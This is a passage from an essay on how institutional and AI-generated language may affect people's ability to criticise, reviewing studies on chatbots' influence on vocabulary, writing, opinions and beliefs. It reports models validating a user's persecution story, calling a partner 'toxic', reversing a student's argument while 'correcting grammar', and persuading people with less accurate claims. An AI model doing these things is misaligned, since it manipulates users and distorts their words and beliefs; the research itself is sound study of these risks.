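Critics of market language say that people who learn to describe schools and hospitals in terms of customers and returns lose sight of those institutions' other purposes, and critics of party-state language say much the same about citizens who learn to call every opponent an enemy of the people. Academic critical theory faces the charge too. History Reclaimed's *Truth and Decolonising Discourses* argues that theories about "decolonising" knowledge lack adequate criteria for testing whether their claims are true.

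A student who has learned to hear every objection as a defence of privilege would have lost some ability to weigh criticism, as would an economics student who hears every objection as ignorance of economics. Whether many students of either kind exist is a factual question. Anyone who concludes that the Communist Party has captured its members' thinking because they use stock phrases must accept the same kind of evidence against economists and critical theorists, or find better evidence for all three claims.

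### Where a belief came from

People who allege capture often do no more than trace a belief to its source. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan observes that this seems to undermine Greek religion, although the gods might still happen to look like people. Inferring that a belief is false from where it came from is the genetic fallacy, a term that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced in 1934. At about that time, the Nazis were condemning theories for their "Jewish origin", including those of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had lost his post in Berlin. Reichenbach insisted that a theory's origin and its justification were separate questions.

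A belief's origin can still be relevant. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of a man who believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. An origin is worrying when it has nothing to do with whether the belief is true, as when someone believes something only because everybody else believed it where she grew up.

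Srinivasan doubts that philosophers can turn this worry into a proof that people lack knowledge. The most promising attempt relies on the principle that a belief isn't knowledge if the method behind it could easily have produced a false one. Suppose a sceptic tells her that she is a feminist only because of leftist indoctrination, and that another education would have given her other beliefs. She can reply that her method was to reflect on women's experiences, and that believing whatever one's teachers say is a different and worse method. The sceptic will say that she is assuming what she needs to prove, but he describes her method in a way that assumes she is wrong. His principle about knowledge is also open to the same challenge as her feminism, since philosophers who trained recently at Oxford are much more likely to accept it.

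A charge of capture can be made without claiming that anyone's beliefs are false. *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* argues that a concept may deserve criticism even when people use it to say true things. For example, the Western Electric researchers' account of B was probably true, but it left out his complaint about the piece rate. A concept's history can help show who introduced it and what it replaced, but testing for capture also requires finding out what people can no longer notice or explain.

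### Real interests

Lukes's third dimension of power is similarly hard to test. If power shapes what people want, an observer cannot detect it by asking them what they want. Lukes therefore compared their stated wants with their real interests, meaning roughly what they would choose if they were free of that power.

The political scientist Nelson Polsby had already objected to this kind of argument in 1963. He argued that if analysts may decide what a class's real interests are, they can diagnose false consciousness whenever members of that class disagree with them.

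Lukes's best example, Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, avoids much of this trouble. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the issue from coming up even though the company did very little. Almost everyone would prefer clean air if it didn't threaten their job, so Lukes did not have to assume much about the residents' interests. But the residents may have known what was wrong with the air and kept quiet because they feared for their jobs.

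Interests are usually less obvious than this. Sally Haslanger (2021), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, quotes Adam Smith's remark that an eighteenth-century labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Custom had made it a necessity. Haslanger asks whose interests a critic should protect when society has shaped the person who has them. Haslanger herself has an interest in fitting easily into the role of a white woman, because failing to do so would disadvantage her, but also in ending the arrangement that gives the role its meaning. Lukes accepted in a later edition of his book that people have many interests, which can conflict.

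The concept of epistemic capture does not need the idea of real interests, because it concerns whether people are able to criticise a system. If a resident of Gary can explain exactly what the smoke from the steelworks does to her lungs, and says she would still rather have the steelworks, she has not lost that ability, whatever her real interests are.

### Whether people would drop the belief

Geuss and Bernard Williams proposed a test that relies on people's own judgement. Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) sets out his critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. To apply it, a critic tells people how they came to accept the justification and asks whether they still would. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) quotes an earlier book in which Williams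 says that someone who learns that she accepts a moral claim only because of another person's power "will have no reason to go on accepting it". Geuss calls beliefs that fail such a test "reflectively unacceptable".

The test works well on a postmaster who believes she owes £1,000. Suppose her only evidence is a Horizon printout, and her only reason to trust the printout is that the Post Office, which is demanding the money, told her the system was reliable. Once she sees this, she has no reason to believe she owes the money. If she had also counted the cash and found £1,000 missing, she would still have a reason to believe it.

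The word "only" therefore matters. Most people know that seven eights are fifty-six because the state made them go to school. Realising where the belief came from gives them no reason to doubt it, since they can check it by counting seven rows of eight coins. Political beliefs usually have several causes, and Williams admits that the difficulty is deciding what counts as "produced by" power.

Aytac argues that the test also picks out people whom nobody is dominating. Someone may accept her government because its power over other people is part of how she sees herself. Marx's English workers, who saw themselves as members of the ruling nation, might be an example. British power over Ireland helped to produce their loyalty, but Britain was not coercing them by ruling the Irish. Aytac concludes that the test detects a fault in how people came to a belief rather than domination.

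The result may also be misleading in either direction. A loyal Party member who hears that her school taught her to trust the Party may say that the school was right. If the school also taught her which sources to believe, her answer doesn't show that she could have noticed its mistakes. Other people may abandon a good belief because they heard an embarrassing story about its origin. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a psychology paper, reports that philosophers had argued at length over whether such explanations should undermine beliefs, but that there was no known research on whether people think they do.

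### Criticism from inside an ideology

Critics who bring in values from outside a society risk ordering its members about for their own good, while critics who use only local values may find that those values support the arrangement they want to change. Haslanger takes this dilemma from the philosopher Axel Honneth, but thinks it wrongly assumes that the critics and the people affected are different people. In consciousness-raising groups they are the same people, and she sets out how such a group can reach a justified criticism.

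Criticism often begins with somebody's gut refusal to go along with something. At first this is only a complaint, and it gives nobody else a reason to act. The person then talks to others in her position to find out whether the fault is her own, one unpleasant man's, or part of a pattern. The group may need new words to describe what they find. Members of the Combahee River Collective, for example, coined "smart-ugly" after finding that people had treated all of them as "smart" and therefore "ugly". The group then forms a hypothesis about which practice causes the harm, and tests it against whatever evidence they can get, including evidence from outside the group. If the evidence supports the hypothesis, they make a moral claim on other people. Haslanger calls this a *pro tanto* claim, meaning that it carries weight but other considerations may outweigh it.

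One of her examples comes from a Maryland high school where, in 2019, some girls learned that boys had rated their looks on a list, with scores from 5.5 to 9.4 given to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. Forty girls protested that this was not enough, and at a two-and-a-half-hour meeting several described earlier harassment and abuse. The boy responsible for the list later said that making it hadn't seemed so terrible when that kind of talk was normal.

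Haslanger also explains how critics can arise inside an ideology. Everyone moves between several social worlds, such as home and work, and the differences between them make people notice things they might otherwise miss. She doesn't think a single ideology holds an unjust society together, so in her view critics can use one part of their culture to question another.

Anti-vaccine parents and neo-Nazis can go through most of the same process. They meet, compare experiences, learn new words and feel that they finally see what is going on. Haslanger replies that their hypotheses fail when people test them against evidence. She does not expect this to persuade them, because she separates whether a criticism is justified from whether it will enlighten anyone.

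Haslanger's answer makes outside evidence decisive and gives very little weight to the sense of sudden insight. This works for claims about vaccines, but she admits that evidence cannot refute every misguided claim, and that her argument is "seriously incomplete" without an account of objectivity. A group can also be right that a practice is unjust but wrong about why its members used to put up with it. The girls in Maryland had good grounds for objecting to the list, but that doesn't show whether girls in earlier years had failed to see anything wrong or had expected the school to do nothing.

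### Five steps from exposure to capture

Testing a claim that a system's language has captured people requires evidence about what those people can do. The claim involves five steps, and an investigator can look for each one.

1. **Exposure.** Some people meet the system's language much more than others, ideally by chance, so that their existing opinions don't explain the difference.
2. **Adoption of terms.** The exposed people start to use its words.
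3. **Change of belief.** Their judgements about the system change too.
4. **Fewer criticisms thought of.** When someone asks what is wrong with the system, they come up with less.
5. **Failure to recognise a criticism.** They cannot follow an objection even after somebody has explained it clearly.

People may go through only some of these steps. Yurchak's Komsomol members used official phrases fluently without believing what they said. The survey of antitrust lawyers found a difference in beliefs, but the lawyers had chosen their profession, and the survey did not ask them to list objections to the consumer welfare standard. The crime experiments assigned metaphors at random but did not test whether any participants had become unable to understand the policies they left out.

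Evidence for an early step is not evidence for a later one. Counting how often newspapers call patients "customers" measures exposure, or at most adoption. Capture requires a loss of ability, so a claim of capture depends mainly on the last two steps, and the strongest claims depend on the fifth.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a delivery company calls its couriers "partners" and says it "offboards" them when it dismisses them. Researchers recruit 400 new couriers and randomly assign half to spend three months using a handbook and an app written in the company's language. The control group gets the same facts in plain words.

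Before the experiment, the researchers ask former couriers, a union and employment lawyers for objections to how the company treats couriers, and collect ten. They then ask everyone in both groups to write down anonymously whatever is wrong with the company. On average, the control group thinks of 5 of the ten objections and the exposed couriers think of 3. The researchers then explain all ten, and both groups recognise 9. A courier counts as recognising an objection only if she can put it in her own words and pick out a new case of it.

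The company's language has made two objections less salient, meaning less likely to come to mind. Couriers can still understand both, and a leaflet or a colleague could remind them of either. This supports the claim that criticism has become harder, but not that it has become impossible. Couriers might still go years without thinking of the objections if the company controlled every place where a reminder could reach them.

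A courier can recognise an objection without agreeing with it. If she describes it accurately and then explains why she rejects it, she has shown that she can understand criticism of the company. The researchers should also include some nonsensical objections, such as a complaint that the company pays couriers too promptly. If the exposed couriers said they recognised those as well, their score of 9 would be little evidence that they understood the real objections.

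### Results that would show silence or capture

The researchers could also ask randomly chosen couriers from each group to sign their lists and hand them to a manager. The table gives four possible results, with invented average scores out of ten.

| Result | Listed anonymously | Listed for the manager | Recognised once explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Exposed group, lower salience | 3 | 3 | 9 |
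| Exposed group, silence | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Exposed group, capture | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When people are keeping silent, there is a gap between what they write in private and what they will sign. A list experiment could look for the same gap in a single opinion. In this example, the company's language would have made couriers more cautious without changing their understanding. If both groups listed five objections in private and two for the manager, fear of the manager, rather than the company's language, would explain the gap.

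Couriers may also write little because they lack the motivation. The researchers could pay for each sensible objection, much as Chen and Yang paid students in Beijing for correct answers about the news. If payment raised the exposed group's average from 3 objections to 5 and left the control group's at 5, the exposed couriers were able to think of the objections but needed an incentive to try.

Capture would show up as a drop in recognition that other explanations could not account for. The exposed couriers might have been tired, so they should also hear ten objections to a supermarket chain and recognise as many as the control group does. They might distrust the person explaining the objections, so a fellow courier should also try explaining them. If they still recognised only four objections to their own company, even when paid for right answers, the language would have damaged their ability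 to criticise it. If an hour's discussion then enabled them to recognise five more, the capture would be real but easily reversed.

Testing whether a critic gets a proper hearing needs a different experiment. Researchers could show managers a courier's clear written complaint about unpaid waiting time and ask them what it was about. Half the managers would have been trained in the company's language. If they called the complaint a "communication issue" more often than the other managers did, the courier would have lost part of her audience without any change in her own thinking. Something similar happened to Kate Harps at Cornell.

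The design would work equally well for an economics course, a Party newspaper or a seminar in critical theory. In each case, the ten objections should come from the doctrine's best critics, and the researchers should decide in advance how large a drop in recognition would count as capture. Otherwise they will be tempted to call a drop from 9 to 7 capture among economists but dismiss the same drop among people they agree with.

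Three months with a handbook is very little compared with a lifetime under a government, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to governments. But they can compare groups when an institution introduces its language in stages. China introduced new politics textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010, so students of nearly the same age had learned from different books. Chen and Yang, working with Davide Cantoni and two others, surveyed students at Peking University. Those who had used the new textbooks thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. This is good evidence that the textbooks changed students' beliefs, but the published results do not show how many objections to the government each group could think of, or whether students who had used the new books would have had trouble understanding objections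 they had not thought of.

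## What AI systems do to people's words and opinions

Researchers have measured what chatbots and AI writing assistants do to people's vocabulary, style, ideas and opinions. Hardly any have asked whether users can still think of an objection, or follow one that somebody explains to them. The study of Chinese textbooks has much the same gap. There is now good evidence for the first three of the five steps from exposure to capture, at least in the short term, but very little for the last two.

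### The rise and fall of "delve"

When people asked ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, to polish a text, it often added "delve", "showcase", "boast" or "meticulous". These words soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but that may only mean that scientists were pasting in ChatGPT's sentences. People can't paste words into an unscripted conversation, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for the same words in podcasts. The July 2026 version of their study covers 824,634 English-language episodes, after software had screened out monologues and anything that sounded scripted.

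Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so the researchers had to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They used a technique called synthetic control, which meant finding a weighted mixture of other words whose use had tracked that of "delve" in the years before the launch. They chose from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and left out close synonyms of "delve". They then assumed that, without ChatGPT, "delve" would have kept tracking the mixture. If the mixture predicts "delve" in 100 of every 10,000 episodes in some month, and it turns up in 144, its use is 44 per cent above the expected level.

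That was the average gap in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. As a check, the researchers ran the same calculation on the comparison words, and very few differed as much from their expected level. They also tested false launch dates from before ChatGPT existed, and use of the words ChatGPT uses especially often did not grow faster after those dates.

| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after launch | Use in the last six months of data |
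|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above expected | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

These estimates are rough, and the true rise in science and technology could be between 22 and 63 per cent. Sports podcasts showed no rise. The decline began around mid-2024, when "delve" was becoming notorious as a sign of AI writing and a new free version of ChatGPT came out. Some speakers probably started to avoid the word, and later models also used it less. Other words common in AI writing, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed above their expected levels.

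None of this makes criticism harder by itself. An auditor who says she will "delve into" the accounts can find the same errors as one who says she will examine them. Orwell's Party deleted words, whereas Yakura and colleagues found no decline in the words that ChatGPT tends to avoid. Many people also seem to have stopped using "delve" once they recognised it as a borrowed habit.

The researchers also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Each of 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described nine new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed the pattern in the chatbot's word choices.

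People copy one another's words to a similar extent. A chatbot differs mainly in its reach, because one company's choices can affect the speech of hundreds of millions of users. But "mug" and "cup" mean the same thing and carry no judgement. It would matter more if people picked up a word like the Post Office's "exception" and began to take software bugs less seriously. The experiment did not test this, or whether people kept using the borrowed words after a single session.

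### More AI text, and less varied writing

People now encounter AI-written text even if they never open a chatbot. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran about 490,000 English-language web pages through detection software. In July 2026, 10 per cent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third, but this figure is less reliable because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date that software can read, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web. The software also flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages in 2021, so a small share of the flagged pages are probably false positives.

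A larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), estimated that nearly 25 per cent of web pages contained AI text by August 2026. It used several detectors on more than 5 million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. AI text was least common on the pages most central to the web's network, so it may make up a smaller share of what people read than of what is on the web.

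As AI writing has spread, so have some of its habits. According to Bestvater and colleagues, the formula "it's not just X, it's Y" has become nearly three times as common online since 2023, though it is still fairly rare. These counts measure exposure, but they cannot show whether anyone reads the pages or what readers take from them.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts to see whether people's writing is becoming more alike. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and measured how widely the scores were spread each month. After ChatGPT's release, the spread narrowed among stories on the discussion site Reddit, local news articles and computer science abstracts, though the abstracts had already been growing more alike for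 years. Increases in AI-written text tended to come before further narrowing among the stories and abstracts, but the researchers found no such reliable link in the news articles.

A controlled test gave clearer evidence of cause. The researchers had three AI models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. In most cases the polished versions were less varied, but their meaning stayed close to the original. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 87 per cent of the polished versions scored above 0.95 against their originals.

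Polishing also hid clues about who had written a text. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess writers' age, politics and personality from their texts, and it did worse on the polished versions, often mistaking Republicans for Democrats. Someone who polishes a complaint has still complained, and these results give no reason to think she understands her situation any less well. But her complaint may be weaker evidence. If a company receives twenty polished letters about the same manager, its personnel office may find it harder to tell that twenty different people wrote them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

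### When the meaning changes too

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) challenges the finding that meaning survives AI editing. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three AI models. The models changed the essays much more than the students had, and pushed them all in a similar direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

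One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. A model that was supposed to correct the grammar reversed this reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but added that this would change once the cars could be introduced efficiently. This turned the student's objection into a request for better planning, much as the researchers at Western Electric turned B's complaint about his piece rate into a problem with hospital bills.

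The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A similarity score describes a whole text, so reversing one clause in a long essay might hardly lower the score, even though that clause may be the most important one for a critic.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them an AI assistant. Essays that stayed neutral were nearly 70 per cent more common among people who had the assistant write much of the text. The assistant may have made people's opinions milder, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong view may have been more willing to let it write the essay. The comparison is also small, since only 27 people used the assistant heavily.

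Their most relevant evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers look for faults in one another's work. An earlier analysis found that AI wrote or heavily edited 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. Those reviews gave papers scores about one point higher on average. They put less weight on whether a paper was clear or important, and more on whether others could reproduce its results or apply its methods at a larger scale.

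If a fifth of reviewers apply different standards, some faults will get less attention, even if the reviewers could have noticed them themselves. The comparison doesn't show that these reviewers had lost that ability. A reviewer who hands the job to a chatbot may be short of time, or may never have been a demanding critic. To find out whether the ability was lost, the researchers would have to see what such reviewers write without the chatbot.

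Editing an AI draft only partly removes the AI's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised AI drafts to match their own style. Their edits restored some variety, but the revised texts were still closer to the AI's style than to what the same people wrote unaided.

### Choosing from what the assistant offers

An assistant that suggests the next sentence can affect a text's content as well as its style. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Its slant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

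Two later experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same thing for other subjects. These included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The only available figure for the size of the shift, about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, comes from a news digest, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

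*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) investigated how this happens. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played each person a recording of their session and asked what they had been thinking. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for a couple of seconds, which is when people normally work out what to say next. The participants read the suggestion and asked themselves whether they agreed with it, instead of finishing their own thought.

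Participants mostly accepted only suggestions they agreed with, or that at least did not contradict their views. They could also delete anything they wanted to, so they felt in control. But they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested. One man, who had meant to write mostly about the good side of social media, accepted sentences about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Another participant said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant.

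Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. Two people who disliked the assistant's suggestions wrote replies to them, so the suggestions still determined their topic. A trained writer tried to avoid suggestions by typing too fast for them to appear.

The researchers then analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about making connections around the world, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. On average, people with an assistant took 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7 per cent sooner, because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved.

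This experiment comes closer than the word studies to showing that people think of fewer criticisms. Someone who writes with the favourable assistant may leave out bullying because nothing brings it to mind. But the task was to give an opinion, and nobody asked the participants afterwards to list everything wrong with social media. They would surely have understood a complaint about bullying. The critical assistant also gave people objections they hadn't thought of, so an assistant's suggestions can add to criticism as well as reduce it. The effect depends on what the assistant suggests, and these assistants were deliberately one-sided.

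### How the writer comes across

AI writing tools can also change a complaint before it reaches the reader. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI model wrote another version based on either the person's paragraph, a list of their reasons, or just a rating of how far they agreed. The writers edited the AI version until it expressed their opinion. Readers then judged both versions without knowing how they had been written.

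| Readers' impression | Change with AI, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were richer and better educated. The effects were smaller when the AI model started from a full paragraph, but they did not disappear.

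Writers said they would not want to seem more extreme than they were. Yet they edited the AI version only 23 per cent of the time, and in 63 per cent of cases they preferred it to their own. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. In a second study, warning people about the distortions changed neither how often they edited the text nor which version they chose. A method for making the AI version less extreme worked, but people then liked the text less.

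The results are mixed for someone with a grievance. Confidence changed most, by about 18 points, for people whose own writing sounded unsure, and by under 3 points for people who already sounded confident. A postmaster who had never written a formal letter might be taken more seriously with an assistant's help. In a further test, readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more.

She might also sound less angry than she is, which could lead a reader to think that not much is wrong. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical case, with no data behind it, in which a company makes its assistants more soothing. If the training data had often marked anger about policing as abusive, but not anger about taxes, the change might tone down complaints about policing more than complaints about taxes. Röttger and colleagues studied paragraphs of political opinion, so their results don't show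 whether an official would be more or less likely to act on a complaint written with AI help.

### Arguing with a chatbot

In all of these studies, the influence was a side effect of getting help with writing. Other researchers have told AI models to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. In one of the three experiments, conversations with leading models of the time moved people's ratings about 9 to 12 points more than in a control group.

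The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with information. Telling a model to focus on information shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

When the researchers went back to some of the participants a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. Over longer periods it fades further. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. The AI had initially shifted opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. Expert human persuaders had shifted them by 7.3 points, of which 0.4 remained, too little to distinguish from zero.

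The effect's decline suggests that participants could still change their minds back and kept using other sources of opinion. However, they had only one or two conversations on a subject. Someone who asks a chatbot about politics every day might never go months without it, and so might never have the time away in which an opinion can drift back. The experiments also measured whether people agreed with a statement, not whether they could still explain the case against it. A participant who had just moved ten points might be able to explain both sides better than before.

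In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people who discussed an issue aloud with an AI changed their opinions even when the researchers had given the AI no position to argue for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. It isn't clear why warnings help here when they failed with autocomplete. Perhaps people find it easier to resist someone else's argument than a suggestion that appears in the middle of their own writing.

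### When the chatbot is right

An AI model that changes people's minds can also correct their mistakes. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Those who discussed the theory with a chatbot that responded to the reasons they gave were about 20 per cent less convinced of it afterwards, on average, and the change lasted at least two months.

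*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on what makes such corrections less effective. In late 2025 and early 2026, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. The researchers had instructed the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Participants who first read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed were harder to persuade. The same suspicion would also have protected them from a misleading model.

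Such corrections may improve people's ability to criticise, because a person who blames a secret plot for her low wages is unlikely to find out what is causing them. But people can agree with economists without being able to question them, as the dispute over the consumer welfare standard shows. A person could finish the conversation with a more accurate belief but no better idea of how to check it. Neither experiment was designed to test whether people had become better critics.

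### Handing over a belief

People have always relied on notebooks and address books to remember things for them. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, extend the idea to belief offloading, in which someone uses an outside source, here an AI system, to form, keep or revise a belief. They set three conditions:

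1. The person holds the belief at least partly because of what the AI system produced.
2. She reasons or acts on it.
3. It goes on guiding her after the conversation is over.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it recommends Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. He keeps shopping there and in time comes to see himself as the sort of person who shops there. Without the recommendation, he might have gone to a cheaper shop and mixed with different people.

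A friend's advice could have had the same result. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a friend passes on her own belief, whereas a chatbot puts together an answer the user would not have reached alone. They also point out that millions of people consult the same few systems, so a change to one of them could move many beliefs at once. The second point is stronger, because friends and newspapers also come up with answers people would not have reached alone.

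The definition applies whether or not the belief is true and whether or not the person could defend it. A patient who learns from a chatbot that antibiotics don't work on viruses, and stops asking her doctor for them, meets all three conditions, even though she can now judge her treatment better than before. Belief offloading becomes a problem for criticism when people can no longer tell whether an answer is wrong, or stop trying to. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often that happens. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) list offloading, persuasion, and feedback between human and AI writing as the three main ways AI could damage people's reasoning. They also think AI could greatly improve people's reasoning, though not by default.

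### One and a half million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use a chatbot of their own accord, whereas experiments put them in situations they might never choose. The researchers used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and did not read users' messages themselves. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

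They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered if she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. A single conversation rarely shows what happened next, so the software mostly rated the potential for these outcomes. In some conversations, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote all of a user's messages in a romance, which the user seems to have sent unchanged.

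Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a user might come away with a distorted picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so that could still be a large number of conversations. Both severe and milder cases were more common when users discussed relationships and lifestyle. Users rated conversations with such cases higher than average, which is a problem for companies that train their models on what users like. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

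Sharma and colleagues write that their definition of disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest from developers is short of time and asks a chatbot to write her comment to the authorities. If the comment doesn't say what she thinks, she is disempowered, even though she could have written a good one herself. She still holds her objection, but the authorities haven't heard it. Losing the ability to write such a comment after years of relying on a chatbot would be a different problem, which a study of single conversations cannot detect.

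In a few cases, users who had sent messages Claude wrote for them came back to say they regretted it. "It wasn't me," one wrote, and another wished they had listened to their own intuition. They had followed bad advice, but they could see what was wrong with it and say so.

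## Whether AI makes AI and its makers harder to criticise

The users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written could still say what was wrong with the messages. Criticising the chatbot or its maker might be harder, because many people now use chatbots to look things up, summarise the news and put their complaints into words. The Post Office had a similar advantage when it answered complaints about Horizon with figures from Horizon. Several recent theories describe how AI could weaken criticism, but most concern criticism in general rather than criticism of AI companies.

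### Missing experiences and majority defaults

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, extended Fricker's work on hermeneutical injustice to systems that produce text and images. They introduced the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where such a system erases or misrepresents a marginalised group because it lacks the cultural knowledge to interpret the group's experience. Their example, which comes from a blogger, is a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney in which a time traveller takes group selfies with people from the past. Native Americans and Japanese warriors smile at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile alongside Aztecs.

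The blogger noticed and explained the mistake, so the pictures had not damaged that critic's abilities. The theory matters more for someone who has no name for her experience and asks a chatbot about it. If the chatbot calls it a personality clash, it does to her roughly what the Cornell ombudsman did to Kate Harps. Kay and colleagues do not test whether this happens.

Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue more broadly in *Epistemic Subordination* that AI makes the majority's way of knowing the default and treats every other way as a deviation. Models learn mainly from the internet, where English-language and Western material dominates. Training converts this text into billions of numbers, and nobody can trace an answer back to its source or remove one culture's assumptions. Companies later adjust what the model says, but Abiri and Towfigh think this leaves the underlying default unchanged. For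 instance, when Google tried to make its Gemini model draw more diverse people, the model produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

The main consequence for a critic is legal. Under American discrimination law, a practice can be illegal without proof of bad intent, but someone has to identify the practice, such as a diploma requirement. A woman who suspects that a model marks down her dialect can state her complaint clearly and still have no specific rule to identify. Researchers can help her by comparing a model's answers to different dialects. They have already found that models link African American English with words like "lazy" and "aggressive", without having to trace the association to its source in the training data.

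Abiri and Towfigh call the default irreversible. That seems too strong, because they also cite work that supplements a large model with smaller ones trained on particular communities' knowledge. Their theory is about majorities and minorities, so it gives no reason to expect a model to make criticism of its maker harder, unless most people who write online think well of AI companies.

### When a model settles a contested word

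In 2023 a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue. People can reasonably disagree about whether the Bible, for example, depicts sex acts, but a yes or no from a chatbot hides that disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses "ambiguity collapse" to describe cases like this, where a model picks one of several legitimate meanings of a term and bypasses the debate people would normally have about it.

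This could directly affect criticism of AI. Companies train models on written principles that contain words such as "harmful" and "biased", and developers use models to grade other models' answers. In one experiment described in the paper, models told to give "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups, although on some views fairness requires taking those differences into account. Suppose a company used such a model to check its chatbot for bias. A user who thought fairness required considering group differences could explain her complaint clearly, and the company could still reply that the chatbot had passed its bias check.

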